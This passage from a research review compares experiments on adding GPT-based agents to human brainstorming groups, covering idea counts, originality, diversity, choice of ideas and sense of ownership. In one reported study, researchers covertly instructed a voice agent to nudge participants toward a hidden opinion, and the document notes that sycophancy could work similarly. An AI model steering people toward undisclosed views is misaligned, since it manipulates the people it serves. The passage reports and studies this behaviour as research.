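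A larger trial at a Swiss university separates the agent's ideas from the people's. In *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025) studied 96 students, in 23 groups of up to five, who were designing digital products for a course. The students had 15 minutes to post ideas of up to 200 characters on an online board. Some boards showed each idea immediately, while on others students wrote in rounds and saw one another's ideas only between rounds, as in brainwriting.

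Some groups of each kind also had an agent running on GPT-4o. Its prompt contained the group's problem, the ideas so far and an instruction to generate a new idea. On live boards it posted one idea for every three from students, and in the other groups it posted two per round. Unlike the students, it could not build on anyone's idea.

The agent's ideas were much more original than the students', averaging 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44, a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. The table shows the agent's effect on the students' own ideas, also in standard deviations. Each range in brackets has a 94% probability of containing the true effect, according to the researchers' statistical model.

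| Effect of the agent on students' own ideas | Live sharing | Sharing in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | −0.61 (−1.22 to −0.07) | 0.16 (−0.37 to 0.67) |
| Originality | −0.17 (−0.44 to 0.10) | −0.24 (−0.51 to 0.01) |

La Scala and colleagues conclude that exposure to the agent's ideas reduced both the number and the originality of students' ideas, but only the drop in number with live sharing is reasonably clear. Both ranges for the effect on originality include zero. The ranges are probably also too narrow, because the analysis treats students and ideas as independent even though group members influence one another and each of the four conditions had only about six groups. Each condition also had its own classroom, so any difference between the rooms would look like an effect of the agent or of how students shared ideas.

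Even if the students' ideas did become slightly less original, the whole list probably became more so. Suppose students on a live board average 0.45 without the agent and 0.42 with it, which is roughly the drop in the table. With the agent, a quarter of the ideas come from GPT-4o, so the list averages

$$0.75 \times 0.42 + 0.25 \times 0.64 \approx 0.48.$$

The list therefore improves even though the people's ideas get worse. This could also explain why Specker and colleagues' result looks more favourable than La Scala and colleagues', since a model's additions alone can make a list more novel and broaden the topics it covers. These additions can also keep the total number of ideas from falling. If the agent posts one idea for every three from students, the total falls only if students post over a quarter fewer ideas than they would have without it.

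The trial provides less evidence about other aspects of the ideas' quality. Two raters also judged how relevant each idea was to the group's problem, but the researchers used these ratings only to remove irrelevant ideas. Nobody rated whether the ideas would work. The students voted for their favourites at the end, but the analysis doesn't cover the votes, so it can't show whether groups with an agent chose better ideas.

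### A model or another person

A group that could invite either a model or another colleague needs to know how the two compare. *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, by Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues at Penn State, compared them using an analysis plan registered in advance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 pairs). Partners took turns suggesting uses for everyday objects and writing short stories, and the researchers varied who went first.

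According to an interview with Lai and Beaty in McAuliffe's *Q&A* (2026), pairs of people came up with about 10 uses per object, and pairs that included GPT-4o came up with about 12. GPT-4o's suggestions were also longer, at 13 words compared with three. The pairs with GPT-4o seemed more original until the researchers adjusted for length.

Adjusting for length matters because extra words can make an ordinary idea look original. "Prop a door open" and "wrap it in bright fabric and use it as a decorative doorstop" are much the same use for a brick, but the second is more unusual as text. The adjustment could also go too far, since some ideas, such as heating a brick in the oven to warm a bed, need a longer explanation. Still, an advantage that depends on the length of the text is a weak reason to include a model instead of a colleague.

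When all the ideas from each condition were pooled, those from the human pairs were more diverse than those from the pairs with GPT-4o. Part of this difference comes from GPT-4o giving similar suggestions in 72 separate sessions. But people's own ideas were also more varied when they had a human partner. Both kinds of pair explored more widely as they went on, but the human pairs did so more. These last two differences would matter even to a single group.

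People working with a model may need instructions too. Cambridge Judge Business School, describing research co-authored by Yeun Joon Kim, reports that pairs of a person and a model did not automatically become more creative over repeated rounds, but did improve when they had guidance on developing ideas together. The lack of progress may therefore be partly due to how people use the model, and better habits might reduce the human pairs' advantage. The Penn State study gave participants only one session, so it can't show how much practice would have helped them.

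### Separating the partner from the ideas

A partner can help just by supplying good ideas, which a printed list could also do. *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues, 2026) was designed to separate this from the effect of interacting with somebody. In the study, 62 students at the University of Illinois each completed three four-minute sessions in random order. In one, they chatted with another student about unusual uses for an object. In another, they did the same with GPT-4. In the third, they worked alone and read 16 ideas from one of three lists: highly creative ideas from people, uncreative ideas from people, or ideas from GPT-4. After each session, they wrote down the best uses it had inspired, and online raters scored these uses for originality on a five-point scale.

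The researchers tried to make the two partners as comparable as possible. GPT-4 had to take turns and give one idea at a time, in a single sentence without an introduction. The program rejected any message that shared more than half its words with an earlier one. This experiment therefore used a prompt to prevent long answers, whereas the Penn State researchers corrected for GPT-4o's long answers afterwards. The participants knew which partner was the model.

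The sessions with GPT-4 scored 0.11 points lower than those with a person, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hemmatian and colleagues call the two "statistically equivalent", which is a little too strong. Their 95% interval runs from 0.37 points in favour of the human partner to 0.16 points in favour of GPT-4. The data are therefore compatible with a difference larger than the 0.23 points that separated GPT-4's list from the highly creative list, which contained some of the best human ideas.

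A small disadvantage for GPT-4 remains possible despite a second test, which found the data about 11 times as likely if there was no difference. That test compared "no difference" with a range of possibilities that included gaps of a full point or more, which the experiment could easily rule out.

The reading sessions suggest that a partner isn't always an advantage. Originality in the live sessions, with either kind of partner, fell between the results for the uncreative list and those for the highly creative one. A group might sometimes gain as much from reading a few excellent ideas as from talking to someone, although this probably depends on the person. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about pursuing goals did better with GPT-4 than with a list, while those who scored low did worse with a human partner than with a list. These patterns come from testing several traits in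 only 62 people, so they need confirming in a larger study.

The lists also seemed to have a lasting effect. Among participants who had the reading session first, those who saw the highly creative human ideas later scored 0.32 points higher than those who saw GPT-4's ideas. The later sessions used different objects, so participants couldn't simply copy what they had read. But only about a third of the 62 participants read first, an average of about seven per list. If the result holds up, a group with or without an agent could begin by reading outstanding ideas from an unrelated project.

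Length aside, the two experiments agree quite well on originality, as neither found a clear advantage for the model over a human partner. In a third experiment, which Dolan (2025) describes in PsyPost, pairs of people had more original ideas than individuals who used ChatGPT or searched the internet.

Matching another person could still be a good result for an agent. The library may have nobody else to invite, and even if it does, a colleague's afternoon costs far more than running a model. But the colleague might know about the director's refusal, though knowing that wouldn't help with a task like listing uses for a fork.

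### Professionals at Procter & Gamble

The largest experiment, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), took place in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. The participants were 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, which makes products such as nappies and razors. They worked on real problems from their own business units, either alone or in pairs of one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. About half of the individuals and half of the pairs could use a tool based on GPT-4.

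GPT-4 answered when people asked it here, rather than taking part as an agent. In each pair, one member shared a screen and submitted the joint solution. Everyone first wrote five ideas, then picked one and developed it. Experts rated the quality of each solution without knowing who had produced it or how. The table shows average quality in standard deviations above that of individuals without AI.

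| Who developed the solution | Average quality | Share in the overall top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.00 | 5.8% |
| Two people together | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with GPT-4 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people together with GPT-4 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

GPT-4 clearly helped people who worked alone, bringing them at least to the level of pairs without it. Pairs with GPT-4 scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it (*p* = 0.24) and had a larger share of top solutions (*p* = 0.19), but both differences could easily be chance. These two comparisons test whether a group does better with a model, unlike the gap between a pair with GPT-4 and a person working alone without it.

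The researchers suggest that combining AI with teamwork may be especially good for producing exceptional solutions. But a pair uses twice as many people as an individual, so a fairer comparison is with two people who work separately. If each has a 7.7% chance of a top solution when using GPT-4, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.077)^2 \approx 0.148.$$

That is almost exactly the 15.0% for pairs working together. Without GPT-4, two people working separately would succeed 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a pair. The classic result about nominal groups seems to apply here too, since working together brought no obvious advantage over pooling separate work. The calculation assumes that the two solutions are independent, but two people using the same model may well submit similar ones. Somebody would also have to recognise the better solution.

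GPT-4 seemed to make people somewhat worse at recognising their best ideas. Pairs without it picked the best of their own five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs who had it. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. The ideas that people with GPT-4 selected were still better, because their ideas were better on average.

The researchers offer several explanations for the poorer choices. GPT-4 may have made people more confident in their first ideas, or people may have understood ideas less well when they hadn't thought them up alone. Participants also may not have used GPT-4 when choosing, so the figures don't show that its advice was bad.

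Length could again be part of the reason for the higher scores, since solutions written with GPT-4 were more than twice as long as those from individuals without it. But among solutions written without AI, longer ones did not get higher ratings, and the advantage was already present in the five initial ideas, so polished writing is unlikely to explain all of it. Also, only the people with GPT-4 received an hour's training in how to prompt it and a document of recommended prompts, so the experiment measures the effect of the tool and the training together.

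*The Cybernetic Teammate* also reports that the gap between the best and worst of the five ideas was about the same in all conditions. The researchers take this as evidence that AI doesn't make ideas more uniform, but the gap measures only the spread in quality. Five ideas can range from poor to excellent and still all be about scented nappies. Another result more directly suggests that AI does make ideas more uniform. Without AI, technical staff who worked alone proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones. With GPT-4, this difference disappeared. That may be good for each solution, which needs both kinds of thinking, but it also means that the two departments produce similar proposals.

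### Average effects across many experiments

Meta-analyses average the results of separate experiments. They mostly cover people who used AI individually, so they can't directly settle whether an agent helps a group, but they show whether the results above are unusual. Effects in the table are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean more creativity or diversity with AI.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines 28 studies found by May 2025, and *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* covers 44. The most recent analysis of diversity, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), covers 19 studies. Its conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect.

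| Comparison | Source | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity: people with AI and people without | Holzner and colleagues | 0.27 |
| Creativity: people with AI and people without | *Uneven Gains* | 0.54 |
| Creativity: AI alone and people alone | Holzner and colleagues | −0.05 |
| Diversity: people with AI and people without | Holzner and colleagues | −0.86 |
| Diversity: people with AI and people without | de Rooij and Biskjaer | −0.33 |

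If the effect is 0.27, a result from someone with AI would beat one from someone without it about 58% of the time; if it is 0.54, about 65% of the time. The larger estimate shows signs of publication bias, which occurs when disappointing results go unpublished, so the true effect may be closer to the smaller estimate. Under either estimate, the average benefit is modest and similar to what individuals at Procter & Gamble gained from GPT-4.

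The two estimates for diversity differ more. Holzner and colleagues used only six results from four studies, and leaving out one extreme result shrinks the effect to −0.66. De Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate is more trustworthy because it uses 61 results. They found a stronger effect when a task restricted what people could propose than when it allowed almost anything. A real project restricts proposals more than a task like finding uses for a brick does. Both estimates mostly compare people who used AI separately, so they are a poor guide to variety within one group.

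Gains also vary widely around the average, both by task and by participant. In Holzner and colleagues' analysis, AI improved people's product ideas by 0.74 but hardly affected their creative writing (0.05). Members of the general public gained 0.65, while academics and business people gained nothing measurable. The evidence on experts is mixed, though, because at Procter & Gamble, individuals who regularly developed products gained at least as much from GPT-4 as those who didn't (0.43 and 0.32).

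People gained more from GPT-3.5 (0.59) than from GPT-4 (0.09), although GPT-4 did better when the models worked alone. The experiments with each model also differed in their tasks and participants, and the analysis can't fully separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the model, so the result probably doesn't mean that a worse model makes a better partner.

### Why do teams of models do so much better?

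These gains are modest, even though Hu and colleagues' teams of models outscored human teams on creativity by 1.5 standard deviations. That lead does not necessarily mean that adding a model to a human group should help a great deal, because the experiments compare different things.

| Experiment | What the model did | Compared with | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Replaced the people | Human teams | Higher quality of final ideas, mainly through novelty |
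| Specker and colleagues | Posted ideas in a large group | Brainstorming without an agent | More topics and higher novelty |
| La Scala and colleagues | Posted ideas on a group's board | Groups without an agent | Original ideas from the agent, but fewer from people with live sharing |
| *Creative or Uncreative Partner* | Took turns with one person | Pairs of people | More ideas but less diversity |
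| Hemmatian and colleagues | Took turns with one person | A human partner, or a list to read | Similar originality with either partner |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Answered requests | Individuals and pairs without AI | Higher quality for individuals, uncertain gain for pairs |

Hu and colleagues measured how good the models' ideas were, while most of the other experiments measured what people achieved with a model's help. La Scala and colleagues' trial measured both. GPT-4o's ideas were about 1.3 standard deviations more original than the students', practically the same as the 1.29 by which Hu and colleagues' models beat people on novelty. But the students' own ideas didn't improve.

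Much of the remaining gap comes from the agent's limited share of the ideas. An agent that supplies a quarter of a group's ideas can raise their average quality by only a quarter of its advantage. An advantage of 1.5 standard deviations would therefore add about 0.38, even if people's own ideas stayed as good as before. This is only a rough illustration because Hu and colleagues scored finished proposals, not every idea on a list, but it shows why a very good contributor might produce a small improvement. A group could gain more by letting the agent supply most of the ideas, as Koala did, but people would then have less room for their own.

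The group also has to choose among the ideas, so an agent improves the final decision only if people pick its good ideas or develop better ones from them. Groups working with Koala rejected nine out of ten of its suggestions, and Procter & Gamble employees using GPT-4 failed to pick their best idea more than half the time. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a model's best idea reached the judges without people having to select it first.

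The comparison groups also differ, and Hu and colleagues' human teams were a fairly weak one. The experiments with agents in groups don't include a nominal group either, and they don't test the obvious combination, in which people and a model first work separately and then read one another's ideas. La Scala and colleagues came closest by having students work in rounds, but the students saw the agent's suggestions after every round, so they weren't working separately for long. The agent had no clear effect on how many ideas they wrote.

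Finally, the models in Hu and colleagues' teams were newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and many followed elaborate instructions for revising their ideas, whereas the agent on the students' board was simply asked for one new idea at a time. A newer model with better instructions would probably add better ideas to a group's list, but people's own ideas might not improve. Yan and colleagues' GPT-5 agents, for example, did not measurably improve people's film plots.

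## How does a model's presence change what the people contribute?

People have to read an agent's posts while they are trying to think of ideas themselves. On La Scala and colleagues' live boards, students wrote fewer ideas when GPT-4o posted alongside them. If an agent makes the library's planners write less too, the group may lose ideas that no model would have supplied, because only the planners know about the director, the volunteers and the second floor.

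### Fewer ideas of one's own, more in total

In *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model*, Memmert, Cvetkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in people without human teammates. They gave 75 students, nearly all from an informatics department, ten minutes to suggest ways to reduce food waste. About half worked alone. The others could press a button to get three ideas at a time from GPT-3.5 Turbo, each up to 20 words long, and copy any they liked into their own list. Everyone then chose their four best ideas. Five judges, three of whom had co-written the paper, rated these blind from 1 to 7.

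| | Working alone | With the model, own ideas only | With the model, whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas (median) | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Kinds of ideas (median) | 3 | no clear difference | 5 |
| Novelty of the chosen ideas (average) | 2.88 | no clear difference | 3.40 |
| Usefulness of the chosen ideas (median) | 4.43 | no clear difference | 4.90 |

The whole lists from people who had a model were better on every measure, apparently because they included the model's ideas. Among the chosen ideas, the model's had a median novelty of 4.0, compared with 2.8 for people's. Memmert and colleagues report that about a fifth of all chosen ideas came from the model, but that figure includes the people who didn't have one. The 37 people who did could choose at most 148 ideas in total, and 59 of the ideas they chose were the model's, so its share of their choices was at least 40%.

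The fall from five ideas to four is less certain. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, and effects found in small studies are often exaggerated by chance. Still, the fall is in the same direction as the result from the live boards.

The researchers found no clear difference between working with and without the model on a standard workload questionnaire, either overall or on any of its six scales, which include mental demand and effort. They had expected the model to make the task more tiring, since people had to evaluate its suggestions.

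The effect may also depend on the person. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4 and 58 people, Memmert, Mies and Bittner (2024) found that people who had scored low on a creativity test produced more ideas with the model's support. Originality rose for both low and high scorers.

### Why people write less

One possible cause is free riding. People may not bother to add their own ideas when a model can easily produce several decent ones. "I became lazy," one student wrote. Nobody who had the model claimed full responsibility for their list, and people felt less responsible the more of it came from the model. But free riding is probably not the main cause, because on average people with the model did not report less effort.

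Another is fixation on the model's ideas. Some students felt that the suggestions were steering them. The software designers in the bicycle study may have done something similar when they settled early on the model's first design. In the food-waste experiment, though, people's own ideas covered about as many kinds with the model as without it. (With only four or five ideas each, a difference would have been hard to see.)

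Reading the suggestions also takes time. The students pressed the button 206 times, which comes to about 17 suggestions each, or up to 340 words. At 150 words a minute, the reading speed that Seo and colleagues assumed, this would take a little over two of the ten minutes, not counting the time spent deciding what to copy. Losing a fifth of the session could easily mean a fifth fewer ideas. This estimate is rough, because people have most of their ideas in the first few minutes and the students may have read the suggestions later. Still, the lost time could explain the drop even if the students were not being lazy.

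This would also explain why the workload stayed the same, since people swapped some writing for reading and judging. One student said it was less like brainstorming and more like a reading task. *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?* (Houjiang Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift among researchers, from having ideas to checking them. Students who requested more suggestions also wrote fewer ideas, although people who have run out of ideas would request more.

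La Scala and colleagues suggest that the drop on their live boards also happened because new posts from the agent interrupted people's thinking. Rounds showed no similar drop, but without an agent, students in rounds already wrote far fewer ideas than students on live boards, by 0.79 standard deviations. With an agent, the two formats were level, so the agent seems to have cancelled the advantage of sharing ideas live, and using rounds didn't restore it. There was more building on ideas in rounds, where each idea attracted 0.43 direct additions on average, compared with 0.13 on live boards.

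People's impressions are a poor guide to how a model affects what they contribute. Several of the food-waste students said the model had inspired them. Those who felt more inspired ended up with longer lists, but they hadn't written more ideas of their own.

### At the table, beside it or in a private room

Where an agent appears in a discussion also affects how people treat its ideas. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues put Lisa, a GPT-4o voice agent, into video calls with 18 pairs of people who already knew each other. Each pair held three discussions of 12 to 15 minutes on behalf of an imaginary school, in which they invented signature pizzas, planned a course on global citizenship, and prioritized facilities for a school on Mars.

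The researchers gave one person in each pair a strong opinion to start from and the other a milder one. They also gave Lisa an opinion and instructed it to nudge people gently in that direction, which the participants didn't know. Each pair used a different arrangement for each discussion:

| | At the table | Beside the table | In a private room |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How Lisa appeared** | Among the people, just as prominent | Smaller, at the edge | Separately to each person |
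| **What Lisa could hear** | The whole discussion | The whole discussion | Only what that person said to it |
| **When Lisa could speak** | When addressed, or uninvited in a silence | After someone pressed a button to bring it in | When someone went to the room |

When Lisa took part, people examined its points together. The person with the stronger opinion usually objected first, which encouraged the other to start asking questions too. When Lisa sided with one person, that person often softened their position or brought the discussion back to their partner's view, so that the partner wouldn't feel outnumbered.

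However, people treated Lisa, the AI, as politely as they would a colleague. They invited it to speak when the conversation slowed, and asked its opinion on points they had already settled. Each invitation gave it another chance to promote its own view. Participants knew that an AI wouldn't mind a blunt reply, but their human partner was listening, and as one of them said, "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans."

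When Lisa started beside the table, pairs often came up with their own ideas before bringing it in, and Lisa then mostly reworked those ideas. In the other two arrangements, Lisa supplied more of the new ideas and people reworked them. The separation rarely lasted, though, because Lisa could raise a virtual hand from the edge, and most people were curious enough to invite it in sooner than they had meant to. Most pairs then kept it at the table for the rest of the discussion, since sending it away could mean negotiating with each other first.

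In the private rooms, people asked Lisa specific questions, left if they disliked the answer, and chose what to report back. They rarely argued with Lisa and took its persuasion as validation. One pair had agreed that the citizenship course should offer cultural experiences. When one of them proposed a Japanese tea ceremony to Lisa, it suggested linking the ceremony to trade routes and resources. This fit Lisa's hidden opinion that students should learn to see humanity as one connected system. The pair then began discussing trade, apparently without either person noticing Lisa's influence.

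People also used the private rooms to collect arguments for their own side. In one pair, each person asked Lisa for help against the other, and one wanted an argument that would "just destroy their reasoning". Some came back saying Lisa supported their position when it might not have.

The questionnaires partly support these observations. People with strong opinions said they looked out for errors more when Lisa was beside the table than in private. They also reported less slacking with Lisa at the table, but that result is less certain than it looks because the published test statistic corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.056, not the 0.046 the paper gives. People with milder opinions reported no clear differences on either point, though they found having Lisa at the table more mentally demanding than having it beside the table.

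Nobody rated the pizzas or the course plans, so the experiment is evidence of how people behaved, not of which arrangement produces better ideas. The private Lisa also hadn't heard the discussion, which gave it less to disagree with. Most agents don't have a hidden opinion to promote, but sycophancy could have a similar effect. A planner who consults a model alone could return to the group with what sounds like an independent second opinion.

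### Feeling that an idea is one's own

After a session, somebody has to care enough about an idea to push for it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership*, reports an experiment at the clothing company H&M Group that tested whether when people start using AI affects how much they care about their ideas. Moran Lazar and colleagues asked 403 office and shop employees for more sustainable ways to use retail space. The employees worked individually, with 15 minutes to generate ideas and another 15 to choose one and explain it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o throughout, to start with it and finish alone, or to start alone and then use it.

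Employees who worked without GPT-4o for some of the time felt more strongly that the final idea was theirs, especially if they started alone. The Technion seminar abstract *Ideas Are a Dime a Dozen with GenAI* calls this a "spark effect", because the feeling depends on who had the initial idea. People who felt more ownership were also more willing to promote the idea within the company.

Employees' sense of ownership also depended on how an idea developed after it was first proposed. Some employees started from one of GPT-4o's ideas, added what they knew from their work, and came to feel that the idea was theirs. Others started from their own idea and felt less attached to it once GPT-4o had made it more thorough but more generic. The second case is also a concern for the group because the details that disappear may be the ones that made the idea fit the workplace.

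The employees reported their willingness immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether they later promoted anything. All three conditions included GPT-4o, so the experiment can't show how much ownership people would have felt without AI. Strong attachment isn't always helpful in a group, because the planners eventually have to drop most of their ideas, including some a colleague is fond of.

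How a model works with people may matter as much as when they start using it. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which 486 people worked with one of four versions of a model or with none. When the model led in refining an idea, quality rose, but the ideas became less varied and people felt less ownership. A version that left the person in charge and encouraged reflection also improved quality, without reducing variety or people's sense of ownership. Developers can specify this behavior in an agent's standing instructions, for example by telling it to ask how a treasure hunt would work without volunteers before it offers a finished plan.

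### Should people write first?

The experiments mostly support the common advice that people should think before they consult a model, but they don't test everything that advice depends on.

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters when people get access to a model. Sixty people, each working alone, listed points to support a claim about health. Half had GPT-4 from the start, and the other half could use it only after writing at least three points. Those who started without GPT-4 finished with more points, their points overlapped less with GPT-4's wording, and they felt more ownership of them.

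The design favours that outcome, though. Everyone had to produce at least three points, so people who had GPT-4 from the start could stop at three, while the others had to write three before they could use it. Points written before anyone has seen GPT-4's suggestions are also bound to resemble them less. People who started alone spent about 12 minutes on the task, compared with under ten for the rest, although that difference could be chance. The ownership result is more convincing because the much larger H&M experiment found the same.

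*Human-AI Role Allocation in Design Thinking* (Rodenas and Rupprecht, 2026) compared two complete workflows in a 60-minute task for pairs of working professionals. FHWien der WKW's *How should humans and generative AI collaborate in the innovation process?* describes both workflows. In one, ChatGPT produced the first results, the pair discussed and refined them, and ChatGPT wrote the final version or a shortlist. In the other, the pair developed ideas first, ChatGPT expanded and organised them, and the pair finished the work. Both the first and last steps differ between the workflows, so the comparison can't separate the effect of who starts from the effect of who decides.

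Bringing the model in too late seems to be a mistake, since the teams that got DeepSeek late in Huang and colleagues' experiment made the less creative products. This result is compatible with letting people write first, as long as the model joins while the group is still looking for ideas.

Other proposals about timing are still only advice. Memmert and colleagues suggest delaying a model's ideas, as some of their participants recommended, or showing only partial suggestions that people have to complete. Johnson and colleagues recommend setting aside time for people to talk without the agent and gradually making it more prominent. Their pairs often began without Lisa when it was beside the table, but they did so by choice, and the researchers didn't compare fixed starting times. Shaer and colleagues had students write first in every session, so they couldn't compare that order with another.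 None of these experiments tested whether an agent participating in a group should post from the beginning or join later.

Starting without the agent also has a drawback, since many Koala users valued its help in getting started. The library's planners could write alone for five minutes, with the agent silent unless one of them is stuck and asks for help. Meanwhile, the program could have the model draft ideas from only the question and the written brief, and hold them back so that neither side's ideas influence the other's. Then the program could post three of the agent's ideas that differ from what the planners wrote, and pause the agent again while the planners read them.
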